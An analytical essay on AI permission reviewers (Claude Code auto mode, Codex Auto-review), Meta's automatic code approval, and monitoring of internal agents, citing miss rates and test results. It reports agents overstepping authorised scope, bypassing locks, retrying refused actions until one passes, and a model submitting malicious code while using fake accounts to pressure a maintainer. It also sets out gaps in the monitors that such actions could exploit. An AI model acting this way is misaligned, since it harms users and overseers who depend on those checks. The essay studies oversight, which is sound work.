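Claude Code and Codex used to ask the user's permission before most potentially harmful actions. Both can now send these requests to an AI reviewer instead. Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March 2026, and OpenAI introduced Auto-review in April. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August. By late November, new terminal and VS Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

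Anthropic put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93% in March and 97% in August. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Users' settings are stronger evidence of carelessness. In June, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved shell commands in advance, often so broadly that almost any program could run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

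Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. A plan describes in plain language what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt interrupts the work to show one line of code. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the two rates don't measure the same skill. But the contrast suggests that the form and number of prompts explain part of the 97%.

### Which actions the classifier sees

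Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user's own rules permit. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let any program run, because otherwise the most damaging commands would run without review.

The second tier contains edits to files inside the project folder. These go ahead without review because programmers normally keep a project under version control, so they can inspect and undo changes later. Everything else falls into the third tier and goes to an AI reviewer that Anthropic calls the classifier. This tier covers shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes elsewhere on the computer, and delegating work to another agent.

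The classifier is a language model whose written instructions include more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security and bypassing someone else's review. An organisation can add rules and exceptions and list the servers it trusts. The instructions change only when Anthropic or a customer edits them, so the classifier is a fixed proxy between revisions, although it infers what the user wants from each conversation.

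Claude Code removes the agent's explanations from the conversation the classifier sees, because they might persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files, web pages and command results, because an outsider may have planted instructions in them (an attack known as prompt injection). The classifier therefore works mainly from the user's messages and the agent's actions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of dangerous actions when the explanations and results were included. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the agent's actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

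This design leaves out information the classifier sometimes needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts whose wording the agent doesn't control. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code itself checks for such changes and reports them to the classifier.

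### A fast filter and a second look

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without any reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic published these results in March:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated attempts) |
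|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The fast filter alone would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 harmless calls, and the second stage released all but about 40 of them. The second stage can only release actions that the filter stopped, so it cannot catch anything the filter missed, and every dangerous action it wrongly releases adds to the miss rate. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

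Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier can block more harmless calls than dangerous ones. If 10 of every 10,000 calls were dangerous, it would stop about 8 of them along with 40 harmless calls, so five out of six blocks would be mistaken. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach.

The 17% miss rate is less certain than the 0.4% because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. About 9 of the 52 were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and a model might find those harder to recognise too.

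In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a related instruction as consent. In one case, it took "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. As of March, Anthropic had found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

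By November the rules for consent were stricter. Anthropic says the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that the agent will overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. Permission covers one action unless the user says otherwise. These rules guard against the mistake Anthropic found, but users have to know which detail matters.

Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation before each decision, so the ban can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Deny rules don't have this problem.

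### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The planted commands were only text in permission prompts, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved one. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused 6 that the classifier let through. The other cells follow by subtraction:

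| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If they had reviewed everything the classifier approved as a second check, misses would have fallen from 116 to 110, or from 11.0% to 10.4%.

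The correlation between the two sets of errors is only 0.09. Low correlation normally makes a second reviewer more useful, but it helps very little here because the testers caught so few commands of any kind.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, a drop that seems partly due to tiredness or habit. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. Shorter sessions would not have closed the gap with the classifier, because testers refused few dangerous commands even early on.

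These results are strong evidence that the classifier recognises plainly dangerous commands better than people who click through prompts, but much weaker evidence that it does better than a programmer who reads every command. The testers were not working on their own projects, so the study left out what a user knows and a model doesn't. It also used clear dangers, which suit a model with a list of forbidden actions. Anthropic, which sells the product, reported no false-alarm rate for the classifier or the testers. That rate matters because an approver that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

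Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This supports the study, but several things could distort the comparison. Users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work. The safety systems may also flag sessions for different reasons in the two modes, in which case the percentages describe different kinds of session. A model did the grading, and it may miss the same harms as the classifier.

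In March, Anthropic more modestly called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action. The August study is consistent with this assessment and suggests that few people carefully approve each action.

### When the request leaves out the rule

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode on tasks where the user's instructions are incomplete. The test, called AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests with an answer key. The requests cover routine work such as cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. The goal is always clear, but the request leaves open exactly which items the agent could touch or how risky the work is.

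In April 2026, 81% of the out-of-scope actions in this test went ahead, in part because many of them never reached the classifier. Of 253 actions that changed something, 37% were edits to files inside the project folder, which belong to the second tier and so skip the classifier. When the usual command for deleting old files wasn't available, agents often edited the project's records directly and got the same result. Auto mode's tiers are based on the assumption that dangerous actions pass through the command line, but many in this test did not.

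Of the 160 actions the classifier did see, it missed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they chose ambiguous requests.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They recorded every action that an agent submitted for review. Later they added a sentence to each request stating the missing rule, such as that the agent may delete only files belonging to the user, and had each product judge the same actions again.

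| | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked | Missed once the rule was stated | Blocked once the rule was stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 20% | 2% |

Under the original requests, the reviewers could hardly tell authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. Claude Code blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that chance could easily explain in a sample this small. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the out-of-scope ones.

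The reason is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer, however intelligent, could have worked out the rule from that evidence. In terms of the off-switch game, the reviewers had no information that the agents lacked, but an attentive user would have known the rule.

Anthropic's stated policy for "clean up old branches" is to refuse whenever the scope is unclear, and by that standard many of these approvals were errors. But a reviewer that follows this rule and can't tell which ambiguous actions are wrong will also block the right ones. Yang and colleagues ran the actions through nine models under a common procedure, and the setting that best separated bad actions from good ones still missed 29% of the bad ones and blocked 30% of the good ones.

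Switching to a more capable reviewer from the same developer did not solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

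More information about the items helped only when the request also contained the rule. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a reviewer who hasn't been told that colleagues' files are off limits. With the rule included, showing reviewers the results of the agent's earlier commands cut misses from 9% to 2%. For cancelled jobs, misses fell from 60% to 4%, because the command contains only a job number and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Claude Code hides those results from its classifier to defend against prompt injection, which makes such misses more likely.

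Stating the rule in the original request helped more than any later review. When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with this change, none of them attempted an out-of-scope action. Claude Code finished 94% of the tasks correctly, up from 25%, and Codex finished 99%, up from 34%. But the researchers took the rules from their answer key, so the rules were always complete and correct. Real users may not think of the relevant rule until they see the agent about to break it. Auto mode gives them fewer chances to see this, because it also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

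Agents do not always obey rules they know about. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a model continue each of 100 real coding sessions into a tempting situation, such as one where the agent needs to change a locked file. When the project's instructions forbade bypassing the lock, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so, but Kimi K3 sometimes still bypassed it.

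In another of their scenarios, users only asked questions such as "why is this slow?", and agents sometimes made changes in response. Kimi K3 did this about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate. Auto mode's classifier is instructed not to treat a question as permission, but edits to files in the project are not sent to it.

Even a complete request can have hidden consequences. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode approved because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One deployed a project and also overwrote part of its source code, and the other updated a database and also deleted three tables. A person reviewing the command line would probably have made the same mistake.

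*Shall We Approve?* addresses this by first running the command in an isolated environment and showing the reviewer a short report of what changed. In both cases, the report contained a fact that neither the user nor the agent had. This gave the reviewer enough evidence to refuse, and the agent then found a safe way to finish. The reports raised the cost by only 0.2 cents per task, from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

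### Auto-review in Codex

Codex works inside a sandbox, which controls which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. It acts freely inside the sandbox but has to request approval to do anything outside it. Auto-review sends those requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user, without changing the sandbox's limits.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so the reviewer reduced interruptions by a factor of 240.

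The Codex reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it is given the user's messages and the agent's visible comments, actions and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, although it rarely does. This information lets the reviewer check who owns a job, but some of it is written by the agent under review or by strangers on the internet.

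The reviewer refused 90.3% of the bad actions in artificial examples of overeager behaviour. It refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection in three categories of attack. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletions, though the company considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

To measure false alarms, OpenAI gave the reviewer requests that its staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This shows that it will seldom annoy users, but if staff carelessly approved some requests they should have rejected, a perfect reviewer would have scored lower.

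The 7 refusals in 720 are not enough to estimate how many bad actions the reviewer approved. If all seven were justified and the reviewer catches 90.3% of bad actions, it missed fewer than one on average. If it catches only 7%, as in the AmPermBench test, it missed about 90. Finding out which estimate is closer would require examining a sample of the 713 approvals.

Part of the difference between 90% and 7% comes from which actions each test counts as bad. OpenAI wants Auto-review to stop actions that could do serious or lasting damage. The reviewer can approve low-risk actions on its own, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation (OpenAI, 2026). AmPermBench counts every action outside the permitted scope as a failure, even if it does little harm.

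Yang and colleagues could observe this policy in practice because the Codex reviewer rates both the risk of an action and the user's authorisation for it. With the missing rule in the request, the reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as having little authorisation. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, tended to identify the danger but wrongly infer that the user had consented.

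OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee, and its own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. Claude Code has a similar gap because actions in its second tier also go unreviewed.

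### Retries as a search

The risk from retries, about 27% for three attempts against a reviewer that misses one bad action in ten, grows with every further attempt. If a reviewer misses a share m of bad actions and judges k attempts independently, it stops all of them with probability (1 − m)^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

The table applies this to a very good reviewer and to the miss rates that OpenAI and Anthropic measured on overeager actions.

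| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 9.7% (Auto-review) | 10% | 26% | 64% | 87% |
| 17% (auto mode) | 17% | 43% | 84% | 98% |

A reviewer that works well on single actions can therefore fail when an agent keeps retrying. An agent that varies a refused action until one version passes is searching for whatever the reviewer will approve, even if its only goal is to finish its task.

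Both products limit the search by counting refusals. Claude Code's limits are three in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex ends the current turn after three in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. Any approval restarts the count of consecutive refusals, so each product needs the second limit. In the table, auto mode's figure is 43% with a limit of three attempts and would be 98% with 20.

These limits rarely interrupt ordinary work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before reaching 20 mistaken blocks, and three independent mistakes in a row would be extremely unlikely. When several blocks do come together, according to Anthropic, the classifier is typically missing some fact about the user's systems, such as that a certain server belongs to the company. A person can supply that fact, so the limits are useful even if the agent has done nothing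 wrong.

The formula overstates the risk if a reviewer that detects the danger once then refuses every variation of the action. But reviewers are inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's classifier three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16. An agent might therefore get a blocked action approved by resubmitting it unchanged.

Codex and Claude Code also differ in what they tell the agent after a refusal. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same result by another route. In most sessions, Claude Code now names only the rule that the action broke. A short answer is less useful to an agent looking for a way around the rule, but also to one looking for a safe alternative. Most agents seem to be looking for a safe alternative, since in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than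 half of refusals. OpenAI also watches for attempts to game the reviewer.

The limits work differently when nobody is present to take over. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. As of November, it still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working, so only the length of the run limits how many attempts the agent can make. During an overnight job, nobody will notice a long series of refusals until morning.

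### Searches by outsiders

An attacker can search for a reviewer's mistakes too. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several models. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review and 19% with no restrictions.

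The Codex result shows a reviewer making a large difference. The Claude result provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Only 0.09% succeeded even with auto mode off, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The attempts also covered only 72 situations, each repeated ten times. If the repetitions usually turn out alike, zero successes would still be compatible with a success rate of about 4% across similar situations.

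A month later, an outside researcher named Rehberger got much worse results from auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that his main attack on Claude Opus 5 worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger cautions that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. Still, the results show why a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak reassurance. Trajectory Labs had used attacks tuned to an older Claude model, while Rehberger aimed his at the system he was testing.

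Anthropic has used such searches to improve the classifier. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, gave it a collection of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the code and data it was protecting. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Over both collections, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

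### What users still decide

Users now approve few actions in routine work. In OpenAI's example, three questions reached the user in 10,000 actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At one of those customers, the software company Gusto, the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions.

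The customers in the article still make some decisions themselves. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, the manager responsible for the tool configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own code but reads every review that Claude Code writes of a colleague's work before it goes out.

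Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they may be more careful than most. But they sensibly hand over frequent decisions whose mistakes they can usually undo, and keep a few where a mistake would affect other people or a running service. Claude Code supports this with rules that make it always ask the user before running chosen commands, even in auto mode.

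## Code changes approved without a human reviewer at Meta

Permission prompts concern single actions, usually on one person's computer. Code review comes later, before a programmer or an agent merges a finished change into a program that many people share. A colleague reads the change and approves it, objects or asks for revisions. Meta (2022) said that every change "must be reviewed, without exception".

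Four years later, Meta was merging hundreds of thousands of changes without waiting for a colleague to read them. The system is called RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review ("diff" is Meta's word for a code change). Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that human reviewers could no longer keep up. In one year, the amount of code in each human-submitted change rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. Each developer was therefore producing about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands were waiting for review.

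### The funnel

RADAR is a series of checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer. Eligibility rules exclude open-source code, code subject to US financial reporting law, and anything that needs additional reviewers. Human authors must have a suitable job or a record of recent changes, and their team must have someone on call to deal with faults.

A machine-learning model then gives the change a Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely it is to cause harm, mainly a production incident (a fault that affects a running service). An approval model would instead predict what a reviewer would decide. The score is a percentile, so thresholds of P5, P20 and P50 admit the 5%, 20% and 50% of changes with the lowest predicted risk.

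Next, an AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as deleting unused code or adding log messages, and risky ones, such as logic errors or security holes. It approves the change only if every part is in a safe category, it finds no risk signal, and it rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. Someone would have to check outcomes to learn how often changes rated 8 are harmless, which may not be 80% of the time. The change must also pass automatic tests before RADAR merges it.

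The usual thresholds depend on who or what wrote the change:

| Source | Risk threshold | Human review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed rule | None | None, because people approved the rule in advance |
| AI agent without an established record | P20 | None, but a person can object before merging |
| AI agent doing a task with a strong safety record | P50 | None, but a person can object before merging |
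| Human author | P5 | After merging, or not at all |

Organisations within Meta can set their own risk-score thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for AI-written changes so much that these changes effectively skip the risk score and depend on the AI reviewer.

Human authors face the strictest threshold, probably because their past results are a weaker guide to their next change. A person may correct a spelling mistake one day and rewrite a payment system the next, while an agent doing one routine task keeps making similar changes.

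### Earning and losing automatic approval

Many of the AI-written changes come from RACER, a Meta agent that does routine maintenance. It follows runbooks, each a set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. Each runbook must qualify separately for automatic approval. Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents, and people must rarely have reverted (undone) or rejected them. A minimum number of its changes must also have been merged.

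Meta limits how many changes a runbook can merge per day, with caps ranging from 10 to 2,000. It can pause automation after an incident, and a denylist permanently excludes some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive code. Approved AI-written changes also wait for a set period before merging, during which a person can reject them, but this protects the code only if someone looks at the changes.

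Sixty days without an incident can be weak evidence that a runbook is safe. If a runbook has merged n changes without an incident, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true incident rate is about 3/n. A runbook capped at 10 changes a day merges at most 600 in 60 days, so its rate could still be 0.5%. If Meta then raised the cap to 2,000 a day, that rate would mean 10 incidents a day. Raising the cap gradually would expose the problem with far fewer incidents.

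When a human-written change passes the checks, it can merge at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review. A later review can't prevent immediate harm, but it gives Meta a human judgment to compare with RADAR's. Waiving it saves more time but removes that comparison, unless people audit a random sample. In both cases, the author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

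### What the results compare

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 in a day, and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Adams and colleagues report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

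The two safety ratios don't show that the AI reviewer is better than a person, because RADAR handles the changes that Meta already expected to be safest. Suppose that people review all the changes and 100 of them cause incidents, 98 of them in the half with the higher risk scores. The safer half then has one forty-ninth of the riskier half's incident rate, although the same people reviewed both. If an AI reviewer took over the safer half and let through twice as many incidents, that half would have 4 incidents instead of 2, and its rate would still be about one twenty-fifth of the riskier half's.

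Meta's risk score may be good enough to produce differences of this kind. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, regardless of who reviewed them.

The ratios also depend on Meta's counting all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that it didn't merge. If nobody merged those changes another way, they could not have caused incidents or needed reverting. The revert rate per merged change would then be 1.6 times the reported rate, or a little over half the rate for other changes, assuming that the comparison group contained only merged changes.

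A footnote in the study contains something closer to a comparison between the AI reviewer and people. Experts examined all the production incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is useful evidence, but it relies on hindsight and on experts' judgments of what a colleague would have noticed. It also leaves out faults that a person might have caught but that never became incidents.

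Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their safety comparison is not a causal estimate, but they also conclude that safety did not deteriorate when Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50. The published figures cannot establish this because they give one revert ratio and one incident ratio for all 535,290 changes, not separate ratios for before and after the threshold was relaxed. An average can also hide a higher incident rate among the newly admitted changes. If the safest quarter causes 1 incident per 100,000 changes and the next quarter causes 5, the combined rate is 3.

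### Similar claims elsewhere

Other companies have published results that are open to the same objection. The software company Intercom lets AI approve 19.2% of its pull requests, and its *AI is approving our pull requests* calls the system "Not just faster; safer". According to Intercom figures cited in Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*, people reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures compare authors, who probably do different kinds of work, and are weak evidence about who should review the changes. People had also approved the changes that caused Intercom's past outages, but that was almost inevitable if people approved nearly every change at the time.

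At the web-hosting company Vercel, an agent reviews and merges 58% of the changes to one large codebase. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. An obvious explanation is that many changes no longer wait for a colleague. A before-and-after comparison is much weaker evidence about safety, because the code, the tests and the agents may all have changed in the meantime.

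The practice is likely to spread because the main tools now support it. Since September 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub has let administrators allow its Copilot reviewer to approve changes, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default. In November, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub, according to Smith's *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026).

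### A fair test

Meta could compare RADAR with human reviewers by randomly splitting changes that RADAR has approved into two groups. It would merge one group immediately and send the other to people for review, without telling the reviewers that RADAR had approved the changes. Meta would follow both groups for the same length of time and count the faults in each. Changes that the reviewers rejected would have to stay in their group's count, because removing them would make the groups no longer comparable.

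This would show what human review adds after RADAR's approval, but not whether the AI reviewer adds anything beyond the risk score and the tests. To find that out, people could check a random sample of the changes that only the AI reviewer rejected and count how many had real faults.

Rare incidents make the experiment expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

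n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

changes, where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' fault rates. Adams and colleagues don't publish Meta's rates, but suppose that 1 in 10,000 RADAR-approved changes causes an incident and that human review would prevent half of these. Each group would need about 470,000 changes, so people would have to carry out 470,000 reviews that RADAR was meant to save them.

Reverts are probably much more common. If human review cut the revert rate from 1% to 0.5%, about 4,700 changes per group would be enough to detect the difference. Meta could collect those in a day at RADAR's peak volume, although it would have to wait longer to see which changes people reverted. Such a trial could settle whether human review prevents ordinary mistakes, but it would be too small to settle whether review prevents rare disasters.

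### Writing changes that look safe

When a low risk score speeds up merging, authors have a reason to seek one. If the score rises with the size of a change, an author can split a large change into several small ones. This can be an improvement, because small changes are easier to understand. But if the pieces together do exactly what the large change would have done, the total risk may not have fallen even though the scores have. An author can also describe a change in behaviour as a simple cleanup, which might influence an AI reviewer that looks for safe categories of change.

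Agents can produce the same effect without intending to mislead. RACER already revises its code after failed tests and reviewers' comments. If engineers also rewrite runbooks until more of their changes pass RADAR, they select for flaws that the risk score and the AI reviewer miss, as well as for quality. Some of RADAR's rules limit this kind of trial and error. For example, RADAR can't automatically approve a human-written change that someone has already rejected. Other rules look easier to evade. Meta excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", to prevent unsupervised changes to its testing system, but a runbook with another name might also change the tests.

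The study doesn't test whether any of this has happened. Meta could check by tracking how often changes with the same risk score cause incidents. If changes scored in the safest 20% cause more incidents over time, authors or agents may be learning how to get low risk scores, or the code may have changed in ways the model doesn't capture.

The 60-day record also misses harm that nobody notices or records. A security hole may remain undiscovered for years, and programmers may repair a fault without reporting an incident or reverting the change that caused it. Incidents also become harder to trace to their cause as the number of changes grows. At its peak, RADAR was merging more than ten changes a minute, assuming it merged its usual 62% of the changes it reviewed.

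Automation can also make a runbook's record look better than it is. One criterion for letting a runbook merge changes without review is that people seldom reject its changes. Once it has that privilege, fewer people read its changes, so rejections become rarer whether or not the changes are good. The lack of review then helps the runbook keep the privilege.

### How human reviewers change

Human review can deteriorate too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to public software projects over about seven months in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in each person's earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

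In January 2025, people on the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, the approval rate had risen to about 39% for agents' changes and fallen to 29.1% for human-written ones, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Smaller tasks don't explain the rise either, because the typical size of agents' changes stayed about the same.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less carefully after many uneventful reviews. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers would find fewer faults to comment on. The study's four main agents all received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Reviews also came later, after a median of 13.5 hours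 instead of 3.9, which may reflect a longer queue.

The study therefore suggests that people become less careful, but even in their latest tenth of reviews they approved only 42.4%, far below the 93% to 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. Code review may help people stay more critical because it gives them a whole change to consider and a place to explain their objections.

Code review teaches programmers about one another's work. Adams and colleagues think Meta has lost little of this benefit so far, because the changes RADAR approves are unlike those that people usually review. They warn that this could change as RADAR takes on more. If fewer engineers learn how the code works, Meta may have fewer people able to judge the risky changes that RADAR sends to human reviewers.

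### GreenLight and a refused change

RADAR excludes open-source code, where outsiders can submit changes. PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, has introduced its own version, called GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve changes by maintainers, the people responsible for the project.

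In May, PyTorch (2026) planned to limit automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question, explaining that RADAR is "predicated on trust of the author". A colleague would no longer review these maintainers' changes, but the project already trusted them to approve other people's work on the same files. PyTorch also expected authors to read every line of AI-written code that they submitted to its main codebase. One person still reads each change if authors do this, but otherwise an agent's code can reach users after only an AI review and automatic tests.

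AI reviewers also need adjustment when they object too often. In *AI Agents*, Edward Yang (2026) found Claude "overly aggressive" as a reviewer of PyTorch code. Yang wrote guidance for it on when a problem should block a change, including advice that faults already in the code should be fixed separately. Such guidance can reduce false alarms, but it may lead the reviewer to excuse a serious fault.

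An incident in July 2026 shows why it matters who wrote a code change. During cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI (2026) reports that the model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

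One refusal doesn't show how often people would catch such an attack, or that an AI reviewer would have missed it. But the maintainer had the authority to reject a stranger's code even if it looked harmless or appeared to have supporters. PyTorch's restriction of automatic approval to trusted authors would also have excluded this change, since it came from an outsider, but it would not stop an agent that submitted malicious code through a maintainer's own account.

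## Monitoring of AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI agents for much of their research and programming, including work on the models that will replace those agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People can't approve so many actions in advance, and blocking reviewers like those in Claude Code and Codex judge only one action at a time. Both companies therefore use AI monitors to review the agents' actions, usually afterwards, and employees read a small selection of what the monitors flag.

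*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) brings together the two companies' scattered figures on monitoring their internal AI agents, and argues that people are gradually giving up control of AI development. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which has tested both companies' approval systems.

### From transcript to reader

Anthropic has published figures on its offline monitoring, in which a model reads the transcript of an agent's session after the agent has acted. The monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, or one to two in every thousand. Automated steps then filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them.

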